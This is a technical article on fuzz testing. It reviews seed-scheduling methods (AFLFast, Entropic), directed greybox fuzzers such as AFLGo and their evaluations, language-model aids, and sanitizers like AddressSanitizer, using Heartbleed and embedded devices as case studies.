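The researchers tested AFLFast on six tools from GNU Binutils, a collection of programs for handling compiled code, starting each time from an empty file. On nm, they ran AFLFast and AFL eight times each, for 24 hours per run. AFLFast found six vulnerabilities between 4 and 14 times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL never found. On objdump, AFLFast had found about 30 crashes after six hours, while AFL had found none. Three of the six tools did not crash under either fuzzer.

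A separate team ran both fuzzers on 150 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL on average. It found seven errors that AFL missed and missed four that AFL found.

Böhme and colleagues also compared several schedules on nm. Short turns of constant length found crashes fastest at first but fell behind later. After 24 hours, AFLFast's schedule and the variant that skips common paths had found about 50% more crashes than constant short turns or schedules whose energy grew more slowly. AFLFast's schedule found nearly twice as many crashes when combined with both changes to the queue order.

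The formula can also leave seeds with too little energy. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes a small test program on which AFLFast was ahead of AFL after the first hour but found no new paths after 106 minutes. The counts f had grown so large that AFLFast was giving its seeds very few mutations. AFL kept finding new paths and eventually crashed the program. A version of AFLFast with a minimum energy also found the bug.

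### The retest with other seeds and programs

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, tested AFLFast again with other programs and starting files. They ran each combination for 24 hours, generally at least 30 times. The table shows the median number of crashes:

| Program | Starting file | AFL | AFLFast | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | Empty | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
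| nm | Small compiled program | 23 | 24 | No |
| objdump | Empty | 6.5 | 29 | Yes |
| objdump | Small compiled program | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| cxxfilt | Empty | 540.5 | 1,400 | Yes |
| cxxfilt | 16 random characters | 572.5 | 1,364 | Yes |
| FFmpeg | Empty | 382.5 | 369.5 | No |
| FFmpeg | Generated video | 102 | 129 | Yes |
| gif2png | Empty | 39 | 51 | No |

AFLFast's original advantage over AFL held up on Binutils tools when both fuzzers started from an empty file. Starting from a valid file removed that advantage on nm and nearly removed it on objdump. The length of the run could also matter. When both fuzzers started from three sample files on nm, AFLFast led by a median of 4 crashes to 0 after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant.

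These experiments used a newer AFL that had already adopted some of AFLFast's ideas, which probably narrowed the gap between the two. The starting file could matter far more than the schedule. Without coverage feedback, AFL found no crashes in FFmpeg when it started from an empty file, but a median of 5,000 crashes when it started from a generated video.

The number of crashes is also a poor guide to the number of bugs. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt that AFL counted as unique, and nine fixes to the program stopped all of the crashes. AFLFast found many more of these inputs than AFL, but had only a slightly higher chance of finding more distinct bugs in a given run. AFLFast's lead in crashes is therefore weaker evidence that it finds more bugs, but this doesn't affect its faster times for individual vulnerabilities in nm.

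### Entropic and the information in a seed

In *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020) judge a seed by the variety of behaviour its mutations reveal. Their schedule, Entropic, is part of libFuzzer, where a seed's energy sets how often the fuzzer chooses it, not how long its turn lasts. The fuzzer counts features, each a branch combined with a range of hit counts.

If each mutated input showed exactly one feature, and feature i appeared with probability pᵢ, the seed's entropy would be:

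H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If every mutation shows the same feature, its probability is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits, because running another mutation gives no new information. If the mutations are spread evenly over four features, each has a probability of 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. If two features appear three quarters and one quarter of the time, the entropy is 0.81 bits. The paper uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Real inputs show many features at once, so Entropic first scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

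Entropy is closely related to the rate of discovery. After n mutations, feature i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that the next mutation reveals a new feature is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Dividing this chance by n and summing over n = 1, 2, 3, … gives −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is the entropy in natural units. A seed therefore has high entropy if its mutations reveal many features, especially early on.

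The fuzzer has to estimate the probabilities from the inputs it has run. Simple proportions would give a seed that has not yet been mutated an entropy of zero, so the fuzzer would never choose it. Entropic therefore adds one to every count, including the counts of features the seed has never produced. When each input has exactly one feature, the estimated probability of feature i is (Y + 1)/(n + S), where n is the number of mutated inputs generated from the seed, Y is the number of those with feature i, and S is the total number of features the fuzzer has found.

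With four known features, a new seed starts with an estimate of 1/4 for each and an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. If its first 12 mutations all show the same feature, the estimates become 13/16 for that feature and 1/16 for each of the others, and the entropy falls to about 1 bit. After 96 such mutations, it is about 0.24 bits. The fuzzer therefore tries every new seed and gradually spends less effort on those that keep giving the same result.

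Entropic computes a seed's entropy using only features that are still rare across the whole session. Some features appear in nearly every run, and including them made the entropy of all seeds almost equal. The restriction also keeps Entropic from continuing to favor a seed for a variety of features that have already appeared many times.

Böhme, Manès and Cha (2023) report results for 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, each tested four times for six hours. Entropic reached more coverage than libFuzzer's earlier schedule on about 77% of them, and at least 10% more on a quarter. For half the programs, it reached libFuzzer's six-hour coverage in half the time or less. The two schedules were level after about ten minutes, and Entropic pulled ahead later. The programs on which it did worse had about twice as many branches on average, and counting features takes more work as branches increase. Entropic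 also found three bugs that the earlier schedule missed.

The researchers removed the projects' own starting files because coverage often stopped growing early with them. The results, like those of AFLFast's original tests, therefore show how the schedule affects a search that starts with almost nothing. They are weaker evidence of its effect on a project with years of accumulated seeds.

### Rare branches, unexplored neighbours and bandits

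*FairFuzz* (2017) looks for rare branches instead of rare paths. It picks a seed that reaches a branch few other inputs have reached, then tests which bytes it can change while still reaching that branch. In the picture parser, changing the P or the X would send the file back to the rejection path, so FairFuzz would leave those two bytes alone and mutate the rest. On some programs it reached significantly more coverage than AFL after 24 hours, and on others it mainly reached coverage faster. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that both AFLFast and FairFuzz found more crashes than AFL.

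*PrescientFuzz* uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of all the jumps the program could make. It favours seeds whose runs pass close to jumps that no input has taken. Directed fuzzers also use distance, but they measure it to a place the tester has chosen. On some programs this gave PrescientFuzz an early lead, while on others the schedule hardly mattered. In the same tests, a scheduler that picked seeds at random did better than LibAFL's default, which is based on AFLFast, so a comparison with the default alone would have overstated PrescientFuzz's gain.

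According to the PrescientFuzz paper, the fuzzer's mutations determine the level at which coverage flattens out. Böhme and colleagues made a similar point about AFLFast, which can reach the same paths as AFL and differs only in how soon it reaches them. If so, a better schedule helps most when time is short.

Bandit methods treat seeds like slot machines with unknown odds. In Thompson sampling, the fuzzer keeps a range of plausible success rates for each seed, draws one value at random from each range, and mutates the seed with the highest draw. A seed with no finds in 20 mutations still has a wide range and will sometimes get the highest draw, but after 10,000 failures it almost never will. Unlike a slot machine's odds, a seed's odds fall as the fuzzer finds the edges near it, because each new edge counts only once.

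### Comparing AFL's choices with random ones

Fioraldi and colleagues included AFL's score and queue order in their nine experiments. They replaced the score with a random number, with its highest or lowest possible value, or with a version that gave no priority to new seeds. They expected the priority for new seeds to matter most. FuzzBench's *score report* gives these results, on the same scale as the test of the novelty rule:

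| How AFL set the number of mutations | Average score | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 93.52 | 271 |
| AFL's default score | 90.51 | 277 |
| Always the highest score | 88.88 | 266 |
| Default without priority for new seeds | 87.63 | 266 |
| Always the lowest score | 81.06 | 244 |

The random score's lead depends on one program, the Grok image decoder, for which FuzzBench has data from only six of the random-score runs. Without Grok, the random and default scores are both about 93, so AFL's multipliers did about as well as random numbers on these programs. Very short turns were clearly worse, and removing the priority for new seeds lowered the score by about three points.

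The results for queue order were similarly uncertain. AFL takes seeds in the order it found them, partly because simple files then come first and the resulting crashes are easier for people to read. In FuzzBench's *scheduling report*, taking the newest seed first scored 90.33, compared with 82.94 for AFL's order and 80.58 for random order. But more than half of the newest-first lead over AFL's order again came from Grok, and AFL's order found slightly more distinct bugs, 287 against 284.

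libFuzzer has used Entropic by default since Google tested it independently and found a significant improvement. AFL++ offers AFLFast's schedules as options, but its recent 4.x releases default to "explore", a simpler schedule that doesn't raise a seed's energy with each turn or lower it for common paths.

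## Steering the search toward a suspected location

A tester sometimes cares about only a few lines of a program. Recently changed lines are a likely place for a new bug. When a program crashes on a user's machine and the file that caused the crash is private, the developers may receive only a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program stopped. A static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it, may warn that a line could overflow a buffer, and the tester wants an input that confirms it.

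A directed grey-box fuzzer takes suspected lines of code as targets and tries to generate inputs that reach them. The targets come from outside the fuzzer, which needs a file name and line number for each one but not the reason the line matters.

In *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017), Böhme, Pham and colleagues presented AFLGo, an extension of AFL that *BullsEye* (2026) calls the first practical fuzzer of this kind. They tested it on the change that introduced Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private data from the memory of servers running OpenSSL. The change added a little over 500 lines to a library of almost half a million, and the bug went unnoticed for two years. With the changed lines as targets, AFLGo triggered the bug in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs. Katch, a directed white-box fuzzer, failed to trigger it in a single 24-hour run. They gave no figure for undirected AFL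 on this bug, so the result doesn't show how much the steering helped.

### Measuring the distance to a target

AFLGo does its slow analysis once, while compiling the program. It starts with the call graph, which records which functions call which. Each function's distance is the number of calls on the shortest route to the function that contains the target. AFLGo then uses the control-flow graph inside each function to give each block a distance. A block that makes a call leading towards the target gets ten times the distance of the function it calls. Any other block gets the calling block's distance plus the number of jumps needed to reach that block.

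Suppose main calls read_file, read_file calls decode, and decode calls copy_row, which contains the target. The block in main that calls read_file has a distance of 20, because read_file is two calls away from copy_row. A block three jumps earlier has a distance of 23. Inside read_file, the block that calls decode has a distance of 10.

When there are several targets, AFLGo combines a function's distances to them as 1/(1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …), which is the harmonic mean without the usual multiplication by the number of targets. A function two calls away from each of two targets gets 1/(1/2 + 1/2), or 1. A function one call from the first target and three from the second gets 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. AFLGo therefore favours the second function, which is close to one of the targets, whereas an arithmetic mean would give both functions a distance of 2. AFLGo applies the same rule when several calls inside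 a function lead towards a target.

The compiler writes each block's distance into the program. During a run, the added code stores the sum of the distances and the number of blocks in 16 bytes of shared memory. The seed's distance is the sum divided by the number of blocks. A seed that makes the program stop in main, after blocks with distances 23, 22 and 21, has a distance of 22. A seed that continues through blocks at 20, 12, 11 and 10 has a distance of 17. AFLGo then rescales the distances so that the nearest seed in the corpus has a distance of 0 and the farthest has 1.

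### From exploring to homing in

The nearest seed isn't always the most useful. It may be one jump from the target when no input can make the program take that jump, while a more distant seed lies on a route that works. AFLGo therefore borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts poor candidates at first and becomes stricter as a "temperature" falls. After time t, the temperature is:

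T = 20^(−t/x)

The tester chooses x, the time by which the fuzzer should have moved from exploring to homing in. The temperature is 1 at the start and 0.05 at time x. For a seed with rescaled distance d, AFLGo calculates:

p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T

energy = AFL's energy × 2^(10p − 5)

At the start, T is 1, so p is 0.5 for every seed and the multiplier is 1. Suppose x is 40 minutes. At that point, p is 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975 for the nearest seed, which gives a multiplier of 2^4.75, or about 27. For the farthest seed, p is only 0.025 and the multiplier is about 1/27. If AFL would have given each seed 1,000 mutations, the schedule changes as follows:

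| Time | Nearest seed | Halfway seed | Farthest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 6,200 | 1,000 | 160 |
| 40 minutes | 26,900 | 1,000 | 37 |
| 80 minutes | 31,700 | 1,000 | 32 |

The novelty rule stays the same, so AFLGo still keeps files that reach new code far from the target, but it spends less and less time on them.

### AFLGo's results

Böhme and colleagues compared AFLGo with AFL on ten known vulnerabilities to isolate the effect of steering. AFLGo's targets were the functions in each vulnerability's stack trace. They ran each fuzzer 20 times for up to eight hours. AFLGo was faster on average for eight bugs. It was 3 to 11 times faster on the three bugs in the image library LibPNG, and usually 1.5 to 2 times faster on those in Binutils. One LibPNG bug took AFLGo 40 minutes and AFL three hours. On a stack-corruption bug in Binutils, AFLGo succeeded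 in five runs and AFL in seven.

The energy formula can't explain AFLGo's largest gain over AFL. AFLGo triggered one LibPNG bug in 26 seconds on average, while AFL took 4 minutes 34 seconds. The researchers had set x to seven hours, so after 26 seconds the formula gives even the nearest seed only about 1% more energy than AFL would. Some other difference between the two fuzzers probably accounts for most of the gap.

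In a test of patches to Binutils and Diffutils, the targets were 810 changed blocks that the projects' own tests did not reach. AFLGo reached 223 of them and Katch reached 198, but only 139 were the same, so together they reached 282. The researchers explain that Katch can solve conditions that random changes rarely satisfy, while AFLGo can quickly try many routes. AFLGo also found 13 unreported bugs in the current versions of these programs, 12 of them in or near the targets.

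When connected to OSS-Fuzz and aimed at recent changes, AFLGo found 26 bugs. Some resulted from incomplete fixes. In the XML library LibXML2, for example, a developer had fixed a bug in the HTML parser but left it in the XML parser. This test also had no undirected fuzzer for comparison.

### Repairs to the method

Even when seeds are chosen by distance, most mutated files miss the target. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020) cites a measurement that, on average, more than 91.7% of AFLGo's inputs could not reach the buggy code. Beacon stops such runs early. According to *FGo* (2023), it works backwards from the target to find which ranges of values could still lead there, then inserts checks before the program's branches and ends a run as soon as it fails one. If the target in the picture parser were block D, which copies the pixels, a check in block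 C could stop every file with a row length of zero.

AFLGo's distance also counts jumps through code that doesn't affect what happens at the target. DAFL measures distance along the flow of data instead, from each place where the program stores a value to the places that use it. According to *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025), DAFL also instruments only relevant code, and SelectFuzz takes a similar approach. For an overrun in block D, the relevant code includes the part that reads the row length but not the part that reports "not a picture".

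Several targets can compete for a fuzzer's effort. According to *Multiple Targets Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2022), AFLGo's schedule may neglect the best seed for reaching one target because that seed does not look best overall. The paper's tool, LeoFuzz, supports several unrelated targets. *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes FishFuzz as a bridge to general fuzzing because it targets every potentially vulnerable location in a program, usually thousands of them. ParmeSan targets the places that sanitizers flag and steers by distance to them, so the tester doesn't have to suspect any particular line.

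### Comparisons with a modern undirected fuzzer

Developers of directed fuzzers have mostly compared their tools with AFLGo or with each other. AFLGo lacks improvements that AFL++ and LibAFL have since adopted, such as comparison feedback. A new steering method can therefore look good because it removes a delay that a modern fuzzer wouldn't have. Comparisons can also mix older and newer fuzzing code. *Fuzzing* (2025) presents RANDLUZZ, which uses AFL++, and compares it with four fuzzers that use AFL's older mutations, so any lead over them need not come from better steering.

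To separate these effects, Geretto and colleagues rebuilt the directed methods of AFLGo, DAFL and Hawkeye (an AFLGo successor that also traces indirect calls) on top of LibAFL. They compared these versions and the original Beacon with ordinary LibAFL on 40 combinations of harness and bug from Magma, a benchmark of real bugs reinserted into open-source programs. They ran each fuzzer 16 times on each combination, for 24 hours per run. They counted build time because most directed fuzzers have to recompile the program for every new target.

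AFLGo's method was significantly faster than undirected LibAFL on one combination and significantly slower on six. In about half of the six, the bug took so little time to find that a slightly longer build decided the result. None of the directed fuzzers beat LibAFL overall, and AFLGo's simple method did better than its more elaborate successors. Build times explain much of this:

| Program | LibAFL | AFLGo's method | Hawkeye's method | DAFL's method | Beacon |
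|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng (images) | 17–19 s | 19–20 s | 22–24 s | 27–29 s | 1.4–1.8 min |
| Poppler (PDF files) | 1 min | 1.3 min | 61 min | 14–15 min | 11 h |
| OpenSSL | 14 s | 52 s | 2 h | 44–49 min | 35–40 h or failed |
| PHP | 2.5 min | 6 min | Failed | 3.4–3.9 h | Failed |

LibAFL found one database bug in three minutes, while the build alone for Hawkeye's method took two hours. Steering can still help with a difficult bug. DAFL's method found one Poppler bug in all 16 runs, with a median time of 14 minutes, nearly all of it build time. LibAFL found the same bug in only half of its runs, with a median of 20 hours.

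The choice of bugs may have favoured LibAFL. Geretto and colleagues kept only those that LibAFL had reached in preliminary seven-day runs, which excludes any bug that only a directed fuzzer would have reached in that time. They argue that a directed fuzzer only changes priorities and can't reach anything that an undirected one would not reach eventually. That is true given unlimited time, but testers use directed fuzzers because their time is limited.

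There is less evidence about AFL++ itself. SieveFuzz, another fuzzer that cuts runs short, triggered bugs 117% faster on average than AFLGo, Beacon and AFL++ across nine benchmarks, according to its developers' summary on C4DT's *SieveFuzz* (2023) page. *HF-DGF* (2025), a paper on another directed tool, drops AFL++ from its comparison and reports that AFL++ triggered only one of the target bugs, probably because of its configuration. A tester who already runs AFL++ or LibAFL therefore has no strong reason to expect a directed tool to be faster in general.

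Small choices in an evaluation can also change how directed fuzzers rank. Kim and colleagues ran five of them on 12 bugs, 160 times each for up to 24 hours, without an undirected baseline. One vulnerability report covered two faulty lines in the same function. The fuzzer WindRanger was the slowest of the five when the first line was the target, with a median of 2,460 seconds, but came third with 339 seconds when the target was the second line. On another bug, DAFL's median fell from 1,218 seconds to 93 when the researchers also counted crashes that the same bug caused on nearby lines.

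Medians can also hide failures. On a bug in a Flash converter, DAFL's median time was 703 seconds and AFLGo's was 1,066, but DAFL timed out in 17 of 160 runs and AFLGo in one. When each timeout was counted as 24 hours, the usual rank test favoured DAFL, but a test designed for incomplete observations showed no significant difference. On another bug, rankings changed even between groups of 20 runs. Half of the papers that Kim and colleagues surveyed had used ten runs or fewer.

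### Conditions written by language models

A fuzzer can't use distance to choose between routes that look equally long. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a buffer overflow in libpng that only an image with a colour palette can trigger. A PNG file consists of sections called chunks, and the library reads them in a loop with a separate branch for each type. All the branches are equally far from the bug, but only the palette branch leads to it.

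Locus uses a language-model agent to find conditions that an input must meet before it can trigger a bug. For this bug, the agent proposed that the file must contain a palette chunk, and first placed the check just before the vulnerable function. An existing check there already did nearly the same thing, so the agent moved its own check earlier, into the code that handles image data. The PNG format requires any palette to come before the image data, so a file without one by that point can't trigger the bug, and the modified program stops. With this three-line change, AFLGo triggered the bug eight times faster.

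A wrong condition could stop the inputs the tester wants. Locus therefore requires every condition to be a relaxation of the target state, meaning that it holds whenever the target state does. It uses symbolic execution, the analysis behind white-box fuzzing, to look for a path that breaks the condition but still reaches the target. If it finds one, the agent must revise the condition.

The checks also help undirected fuzzers, because an input that passes one covers a new edge and is saved under the novelty rule. On Magma, Locus made directed fuzzers 70 times faster on average and coverage-guided fuzzers 13 times faster, with AFL++ running 15 times faster. SelectFuzz sped up by as much as 214 times, which raises the average for directed fuzzers. The agent does its work before fuzzing starts, so a tester with one target should count that time as they would build time.

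Other recent tools use language models at different stages of the search. *Attention Distance* (2025) replaces AFLGo's graph distance with weights that a small model assigns to each statement. *SeedSmith* (2026) has agents write starting files for a particular target. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a model also chooses the suspicious places, which fuzzing then tests. That system detected 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark and found 41 previously unknown ones in OSS-Fuzz projects. Maintainers have confirmed 26 of the 41.

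Agents can also do the job of a directed fuzzer. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gave them 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and they reproduced more than half. On the bugs that also suited SyzDirect, a directed kernel fuzzer, the agents succeeded more often than SyzDirect and took much less time. They relied heavily on the developers' descriptions of the fixes, which a fuzzer steering by distance can't use. They had particular trouble with bugs that depend on timing.

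### Signs that the steering has failed

One sign of a misleading distance is that the nearest seeds receive most of the energy but their mutations never reach the target. Averaging over the whole run is one cause. Suppose the file with a distance of 17 also makes main repeat a block with a distance of 23 another 20 times. The file's average rises to 21.4, almost as far as the file that never left main, even though it still gets as close to the target as before. Running an undirected copy of the fuzzer for comparison can expose the problem. On one bug in an audio library, LibAFL took a median of 25 minutes, while the version with AFLGo's steering took 2.5 hours.

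The target itself may be a poor choice. Kim and colleagues describe a function that crashes when it receives a length of −1. Eight places in the program call it, but only one passes that value. When the researchers moved the target from the crashing line to the faulty call, WindRanger's median time fell from 243 to 98 seconds. AFLGo's distance also does not account for whether any input can satisfy the conditions along a route. *AFLGopher* (2025) tries to predict this.

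Some targets are impossible to reach. Many of the changed blocks that AFLGo and Katch missed run only on other operating systems or processors. A target is also unreachable if the harness never calls the relevant function. When a target is unreachable, the distance to it stops falling early in the search and stays level. A very strict condition produces the same pattern, so a failed search doesn't prove that the code is unreachable.

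A call graph can also be wrong. When a program chooses which function to call at run time, a simple graph has no edge for that call, so code reached only through it appears unreachable. Böhme and colleagues found that more than half of the changed blocks in their patch test could be reached only through such calls or jumps. If any existing input reaches a target to which the graph shows no path, the graph is incomplete.

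This error does more damage in a fuzzer that stops program executions early, because the fuzzer may stop the ones that would have succeeded. LibAFL triggered one libpng bug in 27 seconds in every run, but Beacon never triggered it in 16 runs of 24 hours. Geretto and colleagues suspect that Beacon often cuts off necessary parts of the program. Hawkeye's method analyzes where indirect calls can lead. It triggered a hard bug in Poppler, which contains many such calls, in seven of 16 runs, and no other fuzzer did so in more than two. Its build took an hour, compared with one minute for LibAFL.

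## Detecting faults that cause no crash

Suppose a fuzzer gives the picture parser a row of 65 pixels. The parser writes the last pixel one byte past the end of the buffer, but still reports success unless that byte held something important. If the fuzzer has already tried a row of 60 pixels, which produces the same coverage record, it discards the 65-pixel file that triggered the bug.

Access to a program's internals therefore has two uses. A signal such as coverage guides the search, while an oracle checks each run for failures. *SoK*, the survey of hardware fuzzers, treats the two as separate components and warns that a fuzzer misses any class of failure its oracle doesn't check for. This matters a great deal for hardware because a faulty chip design rarely crashes the simulator that runs it. Better guidance can't replace a missing check, since a fuzzer could run the 65-pixel file a thousand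 times without recording a failure. A sanitizer's checks can also serve as targets for the search, as in ParmeSan, but their main purpose is to detect failures.

### How AddressSanitizer checks memory

AddressSanitizer (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) detects reads and writes outside the memory a program may use. The compiler adds a check to the program's memory accesses, and a run-time library replaces the functions that allocate and free memory. Each check reads a table called shadow memory, which records the bytes that are currently valid.

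Each shadow byte describes eight bytes of program memory. Allocated blocks start at addresses divisible by eight, so within any group of eight the valid bytes come first. The shadow byte is 0 if all eight bytes are valid, the number of valid bytes if only some are, and negative if none are. To find the shadow byte for an address, the added code divides the address by eight, drops the remainder and adds a fixed number.

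If a program allocates 13 bytes, the first group of eight is fully valid and the second contains five valid bytes, so the shadow bytes are 0 and 5. When the shadow byte is 0, the access goes ahead. Otherwise, for an access of one, two or four bytes, the code adds the size of the access to its starting position within the group, counting from 0. It reports an error if the sum is greater than the shadow byte.

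| Access to the 13-byte block | Shadow byte | Position + size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte at offset 3 | 0 | Not needed | Allowed |
| 1 byte at offset 12 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Allowed |
| 1 byte at offset 13 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Reported |
| 4 bytes at offset 12 | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Reported |
| 1 byte at offset 16 | Negative | 0 + 1 = 1 | Reported |

The last access falls in a guard zone, which is unused memory that the library leaves between blocks and marks as invalid. In the 2012 version, these zones were 128 bytes by default. The compiler also puts guard zones around global variables and each function's local variables. In the picture parser, the 65th pixel would land in the zone after the store, and AddressSanitizer would stop the program. The fuzzer would then record a crash and save the file.

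Another error is using memory after freeing it. Such an access looks legal if the allocator has already given the block to another part of the program. AddressSanitizer therefore marks freed blocks as invalid and holds them in a quarantine queue, 256 megabytes by default, before the allocator can reuse them.

Some errors still go undetected. A byte-by-byte overrun hits the guard zone, but a write to position 500 of a 100-byte block may skip it and land in a different valid block. An access to a freed block can also be missed if the program has since freed enough memory to push that block out of quarantine. A four-byte write that starts at offset 6 of an eight-byte block passes too, because the code checks only the first shadow byte. False alarms are much less of a problem. Serebryany and colleagues fixed the few kinds they encountered, such as one caused by a compiler optimisation that reads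 several neighbouring variables at once.

On a standard set of benchmark programs, AddressSanitizer slowed execution by 73% on average and multiplied memory use by 3.37. Valgrind, an older tool that checks a partly different set of errors, made the same programs about 20 times slower. In its first ten months of use on the Chromium browser, AddressSanitizer detected more than 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 uses of freed memory.

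### Sanitizers for other errors

AddressSanitizer's developers worked out which memory accesses are valid in C and C++, and the compiler can apply that rule to almost any program in those languages. A sanitizer therefore contains a rule about one type of error, but no information about the program being tested or the data it handles, such as pictures or web pages.

Other sanitizers detect different faults. MemorySanitizer detects when a program uses memory that it never gave a value. Copying such memory is legal, so MemorySanitizer tracks the unknown value and reports an error only when the program relies on it, for example to choose a branch. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for operations whose result the language leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. ThreadSanitizer detects data races, in which two threads access the same memory without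 coordination and at least one of them changes it.

The table below compares the first three tools. The slowdowns are averages for 12 programs fuzzed with AFL++ in *SAND* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2024). The shares of OSS-Fuzz projects that use each tool come from *CombiSan* (Marini, Gorter and colleagues, 2026).

| Sanitizer | Slowdown when fuzzing | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 3.6 times | 77% |
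| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | 2.0 times | 57% |
| MemorySanitizer | 46 times | 40% |

MemorySanitizer is little used, partly because it is slow. It also requires the tester to rebuild every library the program uses. If a library that hasn't been rebuilt writes to memory, MemorySanitizer doesn't register the new values and may raise a false alarm when the program reads them.

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer has a different problem, because developers sometimes break the language's rules on purpose. Marini and colleagues found a project whose developers knowingly left some integer overflows in place because similar software does the same. The sanitizer correctly reports these overflows, but the developers don't consider them bugs.

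### Finding Heartbleed again

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug on which Böhme and colleagues tested AFLGo, leaked memory while the server kept running. A client can send a server a short message, called a heartbeat, and ask for the same text back. In an example from ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, the client sends "bird" and asks for four characters. An attacker could ask for 500 instead. The vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check the requested length against the actual length of the text, so the server also returned whatever lay next to that text in memory, which could include passwords and keys.

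A year after Heartbleed became public, Hanno Böck tested whether AFL and AddressSanitizer would have exposed it (*How Heartbleed could've been found*, 2015). AFL could supply input only as files, but OpenSSL receives heartbeats over a network connection, so Böck wrote a small program in which an OpenSSL client and server pass messages to each other in memory. The program saved each message of their opening exchange as a file, and could replace any of them with a file from the fuzzer.

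He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's instrumentation and AddressSanitizer, and fuzzed only the client's first message. AFL found its first crash after about six hours. The sanitizer's report showed a read of 32,768 bytes that ran past the end of a 17,736-byte block, in the function that handles heartbeats. It also showed that the server was still processing the client's first message, so AFL had apparently turned some or all of that message into a heartbeat.

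Coverage could help AFL reach the heartbeat function, but reaching it would not have been enough to reveal the leak. According to Böck, reads past the end of a block usually don't crash a program, and the Heartbleed read didn't either. He didn't report a run without the sanitizer, so his experiment doesn't measure how much the sanitizer contributed.

Böck tried to avoid using specific knowledge of Heartbleed, but he knew that this version had a serious bug in its code for encrypted connections. Wheeler (2015), in *Re: Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, quotes Zalewski as saying that he tries to be sceptical of such claims from other projects and should treat AFL the same way. In the same discussion, Arnold (2015) called the use of saved messages clever but doubted that it would extend far beyond the opening exchanges of a few protocols.

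The experiment also doesn't show that a tester could easily have found the bug before 2014. AFL was barely known then, and Böck had failed to get an earlier version working with AddressSanitizer. The security company Codenomicon did find Heartbleed by fuzzing, but with a tool built for this protocol. Böck's later slides, *Improving Security with Fuzzing and Sanitizers*, report that libFuzzer found the bug in about five minutes.

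### Silent errors in embedded devices

Desktop operating systems turn many memory errors into crashes even without a sanitizer. Small devices often lack these protections. Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018), in *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, planted the same five kinds of memory error in two libraries, one for reading XML and one for encrypted connections. They compiled the libraries for four systems and sent each one inputs that triggered the errors, which gave ten tests per system:

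| System | Immediate crash or reboot | Late crash or hang | No crash or hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Router with embedded Linux | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Camera with uClinux | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Board without an operating system | 0 | 3 | 7 |

In the last column, three of the 13 cases produced wrong results and the other ten had no visible effect. When a crash comes late, the fuzzer may already have sent several more inputs, which makes it hard to identify the input that caused the crash.

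One reason for the differences is the memory management unit, a part of the processor that blocks a program from addresses it has no right to use. The desktop system and the router, which both ran Linux, had one. The camera didn't, and the board ran without any such protection. When a faulty program wrote to address zero, the two Linux systems stopped it. On the camera, that address belonged to the core of the operating system, so the camera froze for a few seconds and rebooted. On the board, nothing depended on the overwritten memory, so the program continued.

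The usual way to fuzz such a device is to check after each input that it still responds correctly. Muench and colleagues tested this on the board for an hour, with a fuzzer set to trigger one of the planted errors in about 1% of its inputs. The check caught 43% of the errors. They then ran the same software in an emulator, a program that imitates the device, and added checks on memory blocks, function calls and other internal events. Together, these checks caught every error. The emulator also processed 19,387 inputs per hour, compared with 12,681 on the board. When 10% of the inputs triggered errors, however, the emulator was slower than the board because it restarted after every detection.

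The researchers built their checks to detect the kinds of error they planted, so the perfect score doesn't predict how many real bugs the checks would catch. They also tested only one device of each type. Even so, on the camera and the board, a fuzzer that detected only crashes would have missed most of the errors it triggered.

### Running the checks on fewer inputs

Sanitizers slow every run, so a fuzzer that uses them tries fewer inputs. To find out whether this is worthwhile, Kong and colleagues compared ordinary and sanitized builds of their 12 programs. AFL++ fuzzed each build ten times for 24 hours, with the same kind of coverage guidance throughout. The table also includes SAND, their own method, which checks only some of the inputs:

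| What the fuzzer ran | Average bugs per program | Distinct bugs in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | 1.8 | 43 |
| Address and undefined-behaviour sanitizers | 5.9 | 102 |
| MemorySanitizer | 2.0 | 45 |
| SAND, with all three sanitizers | 7.8 | 154 |

The fuzzer found more than twice as many distinct bugs with the address and undefined-behaviour sanitizers as without them, even though it made far fewer runs. The exception was pdftotext, which extracts text from PDF files. All of its known bugs cause crashes, and the build without sanitizers exposed slightly more of them because it ran faster.

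The slowdowns in this study are much larger than the 73% in the AddressSanitizer paper. Fuzzed programs often run for less than a millisecond, so the time to set up a sanitizer's tables matters more. The figures for MemorySanitizer fit this explanation. The ordinary builds made between 410 and 2,964 runs a second, but with MemorySanitizer nearly every program made about 42, as expected if each run had a fixed overhead of roughly 24 milliseconds.

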